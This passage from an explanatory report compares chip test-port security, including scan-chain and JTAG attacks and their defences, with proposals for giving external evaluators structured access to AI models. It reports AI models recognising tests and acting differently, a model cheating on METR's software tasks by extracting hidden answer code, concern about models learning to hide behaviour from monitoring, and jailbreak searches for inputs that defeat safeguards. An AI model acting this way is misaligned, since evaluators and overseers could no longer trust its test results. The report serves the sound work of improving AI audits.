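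Keeping the key out of the scan chain does not prevent this, because the attacker reads values calculated from the key. The designer could also keep the registers that hold those values out of the chain, but then the factory could not test that part of the chip properly. Da Rolt and colleagues argue that secure chips need thorough testing more than most, because an undetected defect may weaken security and because manufacturers must test their chips to obtain security certificates.

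Researchers have recovered keys even from chips with newer test circuitry that some engineers hoped would also protect them. This circuitry, common in large chips, condenses the output of many scan chains into a few bits to save time, which hides individual values from an attacker. The chips' keys were recovered from these condensed outputs, including on products from the main suppliers of design software. Many chips also have a second test mode that bypasses the condensing circuit, because engineers need the full values to diagnose a fault.

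Debug ports create a more direct risk. Software developers need to stop a processor and inspect or change its memory, and chips commonly let them do this through the JTAG port. If the port still works when the product is sold, the buyer may be able to do the same. Da Rolt and colleagues cite the first hack of Microsoft's Xbox 360 games console, in which users loaded altered system software through JTAG. Users could also go back to an older version with known flaws that Microsoft had since fixed.

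Two cases show the limits of the rules in IEEE 1149.1. Valea and colleagues describe a 2006 method for copying the memory of portable devices, intended for forensic investigations. The method could use EXTEST, a mandatory public instruction that controls only a chip's pins. Because a processor's pins connect to the memory chip next to it, controlling them was enough to read the memory. Private instructions also created security risks. In a chip for military use, two researchers found undocumented instructions that bypassed all the security features and let them copy or overwrite the customer's design.

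Another chip on the same board could also be malicious. Test data passes through every chip in a chain, so a chip in bypass mode could secretly copy or change the data. It could also replace a faulty chip's responses with correct ones, so that the faulty chip appeared to pass. Valea and colleagues knew of no one who had found such a malicious chip, although researchers often use the possibility to justify new defences.

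IEEE 1149.1 has no built-in security measures, as ASSET InterTech's vendor e-book *JTAG* (2020) points out. The e-book also says there were no industry standards for chip and board test security at the time. Companies and researchers therefore devised their own defences.

### Defences and what testers lose

When the test community debated the scan attack in 2004, one panellist argued that manufacturers could avoid it by controlling a chip's life cycle so that nobody could use the test features once the chip held secrets. Karri was much more pessimistic, according to Design and Reuse's *Scan design called portal for hackers*.

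Smart-card makers commonly follow the panellist's approach. They test each chip fully at the factory and then permanently disconnect the scan chains by blowing anti-fuses, which are one-time electrical switches. Factory testing remains as thorough, but nobody can use the chains to diagnose a chip that fails later. Disconnecting the chains also doesn't stop an attacker who can remove the chip's packaging and touch probes to them. Nor does the approach suit chips in safety-critical equipment, which Valea and colleagues note have to remain testable while in use, partly to comply with regulations.

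Authentication keeps the circuitry available but restricts who can use it. The simplest version is a password, but anyone who intercepts it can reuse it. In a challenge-response system, the chip sends a random number, and the tester combines it with a secret key and returns a scrambled version of the result. The chip does the same calculation and unlocks its test port if the answers match. The random number changes every time, so an eavesdropper cannot reuse an old answer.

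An authorised tester loses very little access this way, but somebody has to manage the keys. If all chips share one key, a single leak exposes all of them, but giving each chip its own key means the manufacturer needs a database that matches chips to keys. Public-key cryptography makes key management easier because the chip stores only a key that does not need to be secret, while the private key stays on a secure server, but it requires considerably more circuitry than a simple scrambling function. The server can check whether a person has permission for a particular operation, so whoever runs it can also refuse a test.

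Designers can restrict access further by giving users different privileges. One system attaches a separate key to each group of private instructions. Another lets two people use the same debugging commands but allows only one to read confidential memory. This could suit an audit, in which an evaluator may need powerful tools but not access to every secret those tools could reach.

IEEE 1687 networks can restrict access more locally with a locking SIB, which connects the instruments behind it only if certain bits elsewhere in the chain hold the right values. A lock with n bits has 2^n combinations. If each attempt takes 1,000 clock ticks at 50 MHz, an attacker could try every combination of a 32-bit lock in about a day, but a 64-bit lock would take almost 12 million years. Designers can also add traps that block further attempts until somebody resets the chip, and "honeypots", which are locks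 that open onto empty segments. Testers keep normal access to everything outside the locked segment. But designers usually build the combination into the chip, so a leaked combination opens every copy of that design and nobody can change it.

Some defences instead make sure there are no secrets to read during a test. A chip can clear its scan chains whenever it switches from normal operation to test mode. This removes intermediate results, but engineers can no longer see what state the chip was in when it failed. Clearing the chains is also not enough if the real key remains available in test mode. Valea and colleagues describe an attack on AES that takes place entirely in that mode, so the switch that would clear the chains never happens. Da Rolt and colleagues describe a stronger design from the group that published the DES attack. The chip starts up with a dummy key, which testers can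 use freely, and loads the real key only when it enters secure mode, where the test signals no longer work. Testers can check almost everything this way, but not whether the chip has stored the real key correctly.

A cheaper approach is to hide the layout of the scan chain, for example by placing inverters at secret points so that some bits come out flipped. This is ineffective because an attacker can run two inputs and compare the results. An inverter that flips a bit in both results leaves the difference between them unchanged.

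### Self-test and short answers

Built-in self-test, or BIST, tests a chip without revealing any internal values. A circuit on the chip generates a long series of pseudo-random patterns and feeds them through the scan chains. Another circuit compresses the responses into a short number called a signature. The tester compares this signature with the one that a simulation predicts for a fault-free chip. A faulty chip could produce the right signature by chance, but for a 32-bit signature the probability is typically about one in 4.3 billion.

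Da Rolt and colleagues conclude that BIST prevents secrets from leaking out of the circuit. BIST also runs at the chip's full speed and needs no expensive test equipment, so owners can use it after installation. But a wrong signature gives very little information about what went wrong or where. Random patterns also miss some faults, such as the output stuck at 0 in the earlier example of a 32-input AND gate.

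Ciphers are an exception because they scramble data thoroughly. If a test circuit feeds the output of an AES block back into its input for several clock cycles, a fault anywhere in the block quickly affects everything that follows. Researchers have reported 100% fault coverage with this method. It does not work for every cipher, and nobody had found an equivalent for public-key cryptography when Da Rolt and colleagues wrote their survey.

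For other circuits, manufacturers can choose the pattern generator's starting values to reach hard-to-detect faults, or run the factory's own test patterns inside the finished product. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Optimizing DFT With AI And BiST*, Lee Harrison of the design-software company Siemens EDA says that data-centre operators have often had to send a failed board back to a factory, where technicians unsolder the chip to test it. Running the full set of factory patterns in place avoids this.

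On-chip comparison is a compromise between a full scan output and a single signature. The tester sends in both the pattern and the expected response, and the chip compares them internally and reports only whether they match. This uses the same patterns as an ordinary scan test, so it loses no fault coverage and takes no longer. The tester can still choose what to test, unlike with a fixed self-test, but learns less about the cause of a failure than from a full scan output. The designers assumed that only reading the scan chain was dangerous, so the method does not stop an attacker from writing harmful values into the chain.

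Da Rolt and colleagues recommend choosing among these defences based on what testers will need later. If nobody will test the chip after it leaves the factory, disconnecting the chains is simplest. If a pass or fail result is enough, BIST works well. If testers need both later access and a detailed diagnosis, the remaining options are authentication, restrictions on what they can read, and tests that use no real secrets. External evaluators of AI systems will often need both, because they may arrive after the developer has finished testing and want to know why a model behaves as it does.

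### What test circuitry costs

Chip makers reveal little about what they spend on test circuitry. Benabdenbi and Leveugle (2022), in *Test of integrated digital circuits*, say that test specifications are very difficult to get from manufacturers because the information is sensitive. They also say that virtually every product has scan chains and memory self-tests, which suggests that manufacturers find the cost acceptable.

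The percentage of area that scan design adds depends on how much of a chip's logic is flip-flops. For a rough estimate, suppose each flip-flop takes up as much space as ten simple gates, and the multiplexer that scan design adds to it takes up as much as four. A chip with 100,000 flip-flops and five million other gates then has the area of six million gates, and the multiplexers add 400,000, or 6.7%. With only two million other gates, they would add 13%. The percentage for the whole chip is often smaller, because memory can fill more than half of it and has its own test circuits.

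Scan can also slow the chip in normal use, because signals have to pass through the multiplexers. If a multiplexer causes as much delay as two gates, a path of 20 gates becomes 10% slower. This matters most on the chip's slowest path, which limits its clock speed. Dedicated test points make both problems worse, so Paria and colleagues looked for an alternative.

Test time depends mainly on the length of the scan chains. If a chip has 100,000 flip-flops in one chain and needs 10,000 patterns, the tester must shift 100,000 bits for each pattern, or a billion in total, which takes 20 seconds at 50 MHz. If the designer divides the flip-flops into 100 parallel chains of 1,000, each pattern takes 1,000 clock cycles to shift in, and the whole test takes 0.2 seconds.

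| Parallel chains | Flip-flops per chain | Time per chip | Tester time for a million chips | Data pins without compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 20 seconds | 231 days | 2 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2 seconds | 23 days | 20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.2 seconds | 2.3 days | 200 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.02 seconds | 5.6 hours | 2,000 |

Each chain needs an input pin and an output pin, so shortening tests by adding chains soon takes more pins than a chip can spare. Chip designers get around this with compression, in which one circuit on the chip expands data from a few pins to fill many chains and another condenses the results. Compression saves time and pins, although the condensing circuit failed to stop the scan attacks. IEEE 1500 offers a similar choice for cores, with a serial port that is slow but needs few connections and an optional parallel port.

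Dave Armstrong of Advantest, a test equipment maker, told Semiconductor Engineering that a large chip might once have needed 20,000 test patterns, but more than 100,000 is now common. In the example above, 100,000 patterns would take 2 seconds per chip with 100 chains. Sri Ganta of Synopsys, a chip-design software company, said in the same discussion that saving even a millisecond per chip can significantly reduce costs in high-volume manufacturing.

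Manufacturers accept these costs because defects become much more expensive to deal with if they go unnoticed. *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation* (Koblah, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) cites the "rule of ten", which says that the cost of dealing with a fault grows tenfold with each completed stage of design and manufacture. This rule of thumb gives a rough sense of how much testing is worth paying for. If a fault costs $1 to deal with at one stage and $1,000 three stages later, and an extra test catches one such fault in every 10,000 chips, the test saves about ten cents per chip. It is worthwhile if the added area, delay and tester time cost less than that.

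## Structured access and API-based evaluation compared

A chip's test port accepts a short list of instructions, and the standard defines what each public instruction does. An audit interface for AI could likewise be a list of functions, with a specification of what the evaluator sends and what comes back. Developers and evaluators have not agreed on such a list. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on protocols for external evaluation and calls the depth of access a central difficulty. But researchers have proposed several lists since 2022, and evaluators already use many of the functions.

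### What an interface can offer

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) catalogued how researchers use models. Ten functions cover most of what outside evaluators ask for.

| Function | What the evaluator sends | What comes back | Tests that need it |
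|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling controls | A prompt, a randomness setting and a number of attempts | That many answers | Measuring how often a behaviour occurs |
| Chain of thought | A prompt | The raw reasoning and the answer | Telling refusal from inability, or spotting that the model recognised a test |
| Log-probabilities | A prompt, sometimes with a fixed answer | The log-probability of each token | Estimating how likely a rare reply is |
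| Fixed model versions | A version name with each prompt | Answers from the same model every time | Repeating a test or comparing models |
| Helpful-only model | A harmful request | An attempt to comply | Finding the most harm the model could do |
| Switched-off filters | A request and a filter setting | The model's unfiltered answer | Measuring how much the filters block |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples, or an error measure to reduce | Use of an altered copy of the model | Uncovering abilities the model does not display |
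| Reading activations | A prompt and a choice of layers | Activations, or a score calculated from them | Detecting deception or recognition of a test |
| Steering activations | A prompt and a change to make at a chosen layer | The answer after the change | Finding out how the model acts when it takes a test for real use |
| Gradients | A prompt and a quantity to raise or lower | The effect of each small change on that quantity | Searching for inputs that defeat safeguards |

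The main sampling control is the temperature, T, which changes the formula for converting scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

An evaluator who can't change the temperature may miss behaviour that a customer with a different setting would see. If a model is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, it picks the first 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the token with the highest score.

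An interface can return log-probabilities for every token in the model's answer, for the few likeliest tokens at each position, or for tokens that the evaluator specifies. The last option is the most useful for finding a particular dangerous reply, because the model may never produce it during the test. Log-probabilities also reduce the number of attempts needed in ordinary tests. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly half the time, 100 attempts give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and reducing the error to 1 point takes 2,500 attempts. The log-probability of the correct letter gives the exact rate in one pass. This shortcut fails if the model reasons at length first, because there are too many possible lines of reasoning to add up their probabilities.

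Evaluators need a fixed version of the model, because a test means little if the model changes halfway through. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have updated models during evaluations, and have switched to weaker or compressed versions without notice when their servers were overloaded. Evaluators also need to know which model they have. Bucknall and Trager cite an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to its developer's use of human feedback in training. After publication, credible sources told the author that the developer had not trained the model that way.

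Helpful-only models and switched-off filters are most useful to evaluators in combination. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests to four versions of a system. It complies with 900 when it has neither refusal training nor filters, 100 with refusal training alone, 50 with filters alone and 5 with both. The last figure describes the risk from an ordinary customer, and it is the only one an evaluator can measure by testing the finished product. The first is closer to the risk from a thief who steals the weights, because a thief can leave out the filters and train away the refusals.

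In the simplest arrangement for fine-tuning, the evaluator uploads example requests and desired answers. The developer trains a copy of the model on them and lets the evaluator query the copy, so the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some tests require more control over training, such as a custom formula for the error that training reduces, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results without giving it examples to copy.

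Evaluators can sometimes analyse a model's activations without receiving them. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in the activations, such as the one that appears when a model processes a statement it treats as false. If a layer produces 10,000 numbers for each token, the probe can reduce them to one score. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher may be able to train a probe without seeing the activations. An interface that returned only the score would reveal much less about the model, just as on-chip comparison reveals less about a chip.

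Steering adds a direction v to the activations h at some layer, with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

The interface can suppress a pattern by removing the part of h that lies along v. If v has length 1, this gives h′ = h − (h · v)v. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). One common way to find v is to average the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as obvious tests and realistic requests, and subtract one average from the other. An evaluator can steer a model without reading its activations, just as a tester can set a pin without seeing inside the chip.

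Gradients make a search much faster. Suppose an evaluator wants to find 20 tokens that make the model comply when added to a harmful request. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are two million ways to change one of the 20. A single gradient calculation gives a rough ranking of all of them, and the evaluator can then test only the most promising.

Sources disagree about whether some of these functions count as black-box, grey-box or white-box access. Charnock and colleagues classify raw chains of thought and helpful-only models as black-box access, and ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues classify chains of thought as grey-box access, and helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access, together with documents and training data. Because a law that required "grey-box access" could be read in different ways, it would be safer for the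 law to name the functions.

### From structured access to access levels

Structured access began as a way to restrict users. Shevlane wrote *Structured Access* (2022) while developers were debating which models and code to publish. He argued that withholding selected information works badly for software, because users either have too little to run it or enough to do anything with it. For example, Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the final piece of code that produced text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could either do nothing with it or find substitute code online and get the whole system.

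Shevlane proposed instead that people use a model without having a copy of it. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, sets rules for its use, monitors compliance and prevents users from modifying or copying it. The developer can also withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's API for GPT-3.

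He saw that this could also serve safety researchers. In one arrangement, the researcher writes a tool that analyses the model's internals, and the developer runs it and returns the results. In another, approved researchers get deeper access and agree not to share anything that would help others copy the model. He also suggested a central hub that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use which functions.

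One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in developers' hands. Shevlane replied that governments could set the rules and require developers to give external researchers a minimum level of access for interpretability tests, which examine how a model works inside. The idea of a mandated audit interface is thus about as old as the term "structured access".

Bucknall and Trager examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access researchers needed. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models used only an API, but none of the 25 interpretability papers did. The interpretability researchers had worked for the developer, used models with published weights, or combined several kinds of access. Seven interviewees said that access determined which projects they pursued, and all seven worked mainly in universities.

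"Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models" recommends a "research API" that would provide log-probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and more information about each model. Trusted researchers would get more sensitive functions, but each project would get only the minimum it needed. The proposal leaves out reading and changing a model's internals because these functions were sensitive and the methods that used them were immature. The paper's count of published studies probably understates the need for deeper access, since it includes only work that researchers could do with the access they had. The interviews partly correct for this.

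Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: functions of the model, information about it, and time. A company can provide much of one and little of another, so they rate each part separately before combining the ratings into Access Levels 1 to 3.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model functions | Prompts, raw chain of thought, helpful-only versions, versions from different stages of training, filters on or off | Log-probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, filter responses | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom error measure, direct access to filters |
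| Training data | Excluded topics, topics with dangerous uses, subjects covered in safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Tool configurations and sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal tests | Statements about the results | Description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
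| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |

The three scales affect one another. An evaluator with only a week can't make much use of hundreds of pages of documents. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline because the evaluator needs fewer attempts. An evaluator who can only send prompts can't reliably find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), even with a complete description of the training data.

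Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach". Companies had already provided fine-tuning, some sampling controls and log-probabilities in various settings. This supports their judgement but doesn't show that any evaluator had received everything in AL2 together. AL2 also omits activations, even though they class limited access to activations as grey-box, so an evaluator would need AL3 to run a probe. They describe AL3 as more experimental because no outside evaluator was known to have piloted white-box access to a closed model.

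Brundage and colleagues published another scale in the same month, with four AI Assurance Levels. AVERI, the auditing research institute where Brundage works, led the proposal. The levels measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, so they cover the company as well as the model. An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and already includes access to chains of thought and logits. AAL-2 takes months and adds grey-box access, internal records and interviews across the company. AAL-3 adds white-box access, continuous monitoring for years and the authority to examine any part of the company. AAL-4 audits are meant to catch deliberate deception. Under this scheme, an evaluator with every function in AL3 could still provide only limited assurance if the company had a more dangerous model that the evaluator never saw.

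The paper also calls for test environments that prevent the developer from seeing or influencing the auditor's tests. Shevlane's first arrangement can't do this, because the developer receives the auditor's tool and runs it. A developer that knew the tests in advance could train a model to pass them.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is concerned about evaluation awareness: a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. A chain of thought reveals this awareness only if the model writes it down. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with AVERI, therefore asks for access to at least raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and intermediate activations.

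Apollo Research also asks for steerable endpoints, which are addresses through which a program can reach a model and send instructions to change its activations. Anthropic had suppressed representations linked to evaluation awareness in its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Apollo Research argues that if a company does this internally, its external evaluators should be able to do the same. It extends this to a general rule of access parity, under which external evaluators receive the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers unless the company shows that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

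Apollo Research would benefit from these changes, since it evaluates models for the leading developers. But its case also has outside support, because Anthropic judged the same techniques useful enough to apply to its own models.

### Evaluation through APIs in practice

An API is the usual way to provide structured access, but most APIs serve paying customers, and an evaluator gets the same functions they do. A public account is the easiest kind of access to get and lets the evaluator choose the tests, but it comes with filters, rate limits and sometimes bugs that appear only after hours of testing. The evaluator also can't start until the model is on sale. The developer can close the account, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models may also face legal threats, which is why some have called for a legal safe harbour.

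Few of METR's public evaluations have relied on such access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. The developer took part in 12, and the other three covered the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it accepts access and free use of models.

Some researcher programmes make API access cheaper than it is through a public account, and others relax safeguards. OpenAI has subsidised academic use of its API, although one doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that experiments large enough for statistical significance could still be too expensive without credits. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, mention OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which outside organisations can join to do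 security work. One commenter knew of no equivalent for the filters that block AI research. Another said that Apollo Research did not have access to Anthropic's Claude Fable without those filters at the time. A programme designed for one kind of work can therefore leave other evaluators subject to the public safeguards.

Pre-release endpoints can give evaluators more access. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, all through an API. It also supplied a setup guide for its coding software and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Together, these covered most of the model access in AL1.

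METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task, in human expert time, that it can complete half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. Deeper access to the model wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating, so some limits of an evaluation have nothing to do with access.

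Other questions do depend on access. METR wanted to know whether further training might teach models to hide bad behaviour from OpenAI's monitoring. It says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish this, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluations have had no access to developers' live internal systems.

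METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR understood informally that the team would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

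Government institutes have received similar endpoints and, in some cases, more detail about safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation several versions of their safeguards to attack. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies also provided details such as filter scores, known vulnerabilities and the design of the safeguards. Evaluators often had less time than the 20 business days in AL1. For example, the UK institute and Apollo Research had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

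Access has improved in at least one respect. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely, if ever, received chains of thought. Within months, four companies provided chains of thought for METR's pilot exercise.

### Shared software and remote access to open models

Evaluators can share test software even when they have different access. For example, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, now widely used, as open-source software in 2024. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for prompting the model and giving it tools, and a scoring method. Inspect runs the test on models from many developers and records each exchange, so another evaluator can repeat the test or check the scores.

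Inspect standardises tests but not access to models. It needs a separate adapter for each developer's API and can use log-probabilities or raw reasoning only where the API returns them. Boundary scan had a shared port as well as shared software, so one program could test chips from any manufacturer that followed the standard.

Remote research services show what a deeper interface could look like. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University in the United States, hosts models with published weights. Researchers use a program called NNsight to write code that specifies which layers to read or change. The service runs the code on its own computers and returns the requested values, including gradients. This is useful because large models need expensive hardware. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Holding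 them in memory takes at least eleven processors with 80 gigabytes each.

In 2023, one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said that interpretability research required full access to the model's code, but that it might be possible through an API in future. Many interpretability experiments can now be run that way. For closed models, the remaining obstacle is the need to keep the weights secret. A service that hosts published weights has no reason to prevent users from reconstructing them, but a developer with secret weights would have to limit what users could read and how often.

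### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Functions | Who runs the code | Who can withdraw access | Time allowed | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane's structured access | Prompts, approved fine-tuning, some study of internals | Developer | Developer, within any government rules | Not specified | Researchers with deeper access keep design details secret |
| Bucknall and Trager's research API | Log-probabilities, sampling controls, fixed versions, fine-tuning | Developer runs the model | Developer, perhaps with an independent board to judge projects | Continues after newer models come out | Limited if results depend on sensitive information |
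| AL1 to AL3 (Charnock and colleagues) | From prompts and chain of thought to gradients | Developer runs the model, or the evaluator works on site | Developer, under agreed terms | At least 20 business days | May depend on a non-disclosure agreement |
| AVERI's proposal (Brundage and colleagues) | From an API with logits to white-box access | Auditor, in an environment the developer can't observe | Set by agreement, with independent mediation | Weeks at AAL-1, continuous at AAL-4 | Standard reports with justified redactions |
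| Apollo Research and AVERI | Chain of thought, fine-tuning, fewer safeguards, activations, steering | Not settled, possibly an isolated environment | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Public account | Whatever customers get | Developer runs the model, evaluator runs the test | Developer | From release until the model's retirement | No prior approval, but the terms of use apply |
| Researcher programme | Cheaper use or fewer filters | As for a public account | Developer | Depends on the programme | Depends on the programme |
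| Pre-release endpoint | Often a version with fewer safeguards, sometimes chain of thought | As for a public account | Developer | Usually days to a few weeks | Developer may review the report or block parts of it |
| Inspect | Only what the API offers | Evaluator runs the test | Nobody can withdraw the software | No limit | Free |
| Remote service for open models | Activations, steering, gradients | The service | The service, but others can still download the weights | Depends on the service's capacity | Free |

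Under all current arrangements for closed models, the developer can withdraw access, which can influence evaluators even if the developer never threatens to do so. One commenter on the forum post argued that METR should perhaps keep any special access secret, so that other groups don't pester the companies for the same. While outside access depends on companies' goodwill, secrecy would keep the burden and risk to them as low as possible. Others were unconvinced, and one pointed out that companies can easily ignore requests. Such secrecy is odd for an evaluator, since the public can't judge a test properly without knowing which version of the model the evaluator had.

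### Minimal access or parity

One argument for giving evaluators minimal access is that broader access makes a model easier to steal. Bucknall and Trager say that someone with comprehensive access to activations could work out approximate weights without much difficulty. Even log-probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally pass ideas between them, and an evaluator's helpful-only endpoint would attract hackers. Each extra function therefore needs safeguards and staff time, and many tests don't need the extra access. For example, a version of the model with its safeguards off and enough attempts may be enough to test whether it can write a working cyberattack. Modest requirements also made boundary scan easier for manufacturers to accept.

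It is hard to decide in advance what access is sufficient. Bucknall and Trager had good reasons to exclude internals in 2023, but Anthropic was using them in its own safety tests by 2026. A list of sufficient access could be obsolete a few years after a legislature passes it. Investigations also change direction, as METR's did at OpenAI when more transcripts arrived.

Access parity solves the first problem because it updates automatically. If a company's own testers begin to rely on steering, outside evaluators get it too, without an amendment to the law. It also removes a common excuse, because a company can't easily call a method worthless if its own safety case depends on it.

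Parity alone has a serious gap, however. A company that tests its models badly would have to give outsiders very little access, and one that wanted to keep a function private could stop using it for safety tests. A parity rule also would not have helped METR's team query the main model in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI says its own researchers could not query it either. The proposal from Apollo Research and AVERI avoids part of this problem by adding a minimum list that applies whatever the company does internally.

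*Model access for third-parties* uses "parity" more broadly. Its author mainly wants outside groups to be able to use the best internal models for their own work, and worries most about models that companies never release. Such access also matters for audits, because METR's team needed GPT-5.6 Sol to help it read OpenAI's transcripts. The author considers unequal access to fine-tuning a minor problem. That may be right for people who want help with research, but a commenter points out that fine-tuning, access to internals and the ability to write the start of a model's answer matter much more to people who study the model itself.

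The same commenter argues that parity will become easier to provide. As models become more dangerous, companies will want systems that remain safe even if an employee is dishonest or an attacker steals an employee's login, so they will have their own reasons to build fine-tuning services that leak little and resist misuse. Once those exist, opening them to a much smaller number of outsiders should add little risk. This prediction about what companies will build applies better to shared services than to the specialised tools of a small safety team.

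A parity rule also needs somebody to compare outside evaluators' access with that of the company's own testers. Outside evaluators can't ask for a function they don't know about, so the company would have to disclose which functions its testers used. Apollo Research proposes letting companies withhold a function if they can demonstrate that it is unnecessary, but doesn't specify who would judge the demonstration.

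## How much deeper access improves an audit

Every function in an audit interface places some burden on the developer, so legislators need evidence that it makes audits better. In early 2024 the case for deeper access rested mainly on argument. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, pointed out that, as far as the public knew, external audits of leading models had relied on black-box access and limited documents such as model cards, the summaries that developers publish about their models. In 2021 Google had told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

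Evaluators who can only query a system can't test every input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss backdoors and unusual prompts that defeat the safeguards. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them, and a system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. Access to the internals lets evaluators run gradient searches, fine-tune the model and study the mechanism behind a behaviour. With the training data and documents, they can trace a problem back to a decision the developer made.

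Casper and colleagues drew this evidence from published research on individual techniques, which they sorted by the kind of access each one requires. The evidence shows convincingly that deeper access lets evaluators do more, but not how much more they would find, because a review of techniques can't compare evaluators who examine the same model with different access. Researchers have since run several such comparisons, with mixed results.

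### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues argue that the debate about access has neglected two other things an evaluator needs, data and computing power. An evaluator who can't get a model's activations might make up for it with more queries or a more powerful method of analysis. To measure this, the researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out an audit task using only the information a particular evaluator would have. They jointly varied how deep the probe's access to the model went, how many queries it could use, and how many weights it had, which was their measure of computing power.

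They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices, then plotted the results on a contour map, where each line joins combinations that give the same audit quality. Where a line slopes, an evaluator can make up for less of one resource with more of another. Where it runs parallel to an axis, more of the resource on that axis makes no difference.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. They rewarded some for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so the gaps varied widely. The largest possible gap was 1. The probe received 4 to 100 queries and the classifier's responses to them. Using more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes, and using a larger probe reduced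 it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense because the gap is a difference in outputs between groups, and the evaluator's main problem is getting enough outputs. With 50 queries per group, a simple estimate of the gap can have a standard error of 10 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point takes 5,000 queries per group.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, got a similar result with models trained on real patient data. They built 32 models that predict how people fare after a stroke and planted a flaw in 24 of them, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. Liu and Yang also let it see the weights of two unaltered neural networks. Its descriptions then accounted for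 95.1% of the variation in the networks' scores, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. They did not test whether the weights would help it find flaws, and its success with queries alone left little room for improvement. These models have only 25 inputs each, so an auditor can explore them much more thoroughly than it could explore a language model.

### Detecting substituted answers

Access mattered much more in Goyal and colleagues' second task, detecting a developer who answers one query with the model's response to another. They trained 1,500 small classifiers for this. To make the deception hard to spot, they took the substitute response from the most similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

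They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen manipulated response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three manipulated responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The manipulated response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

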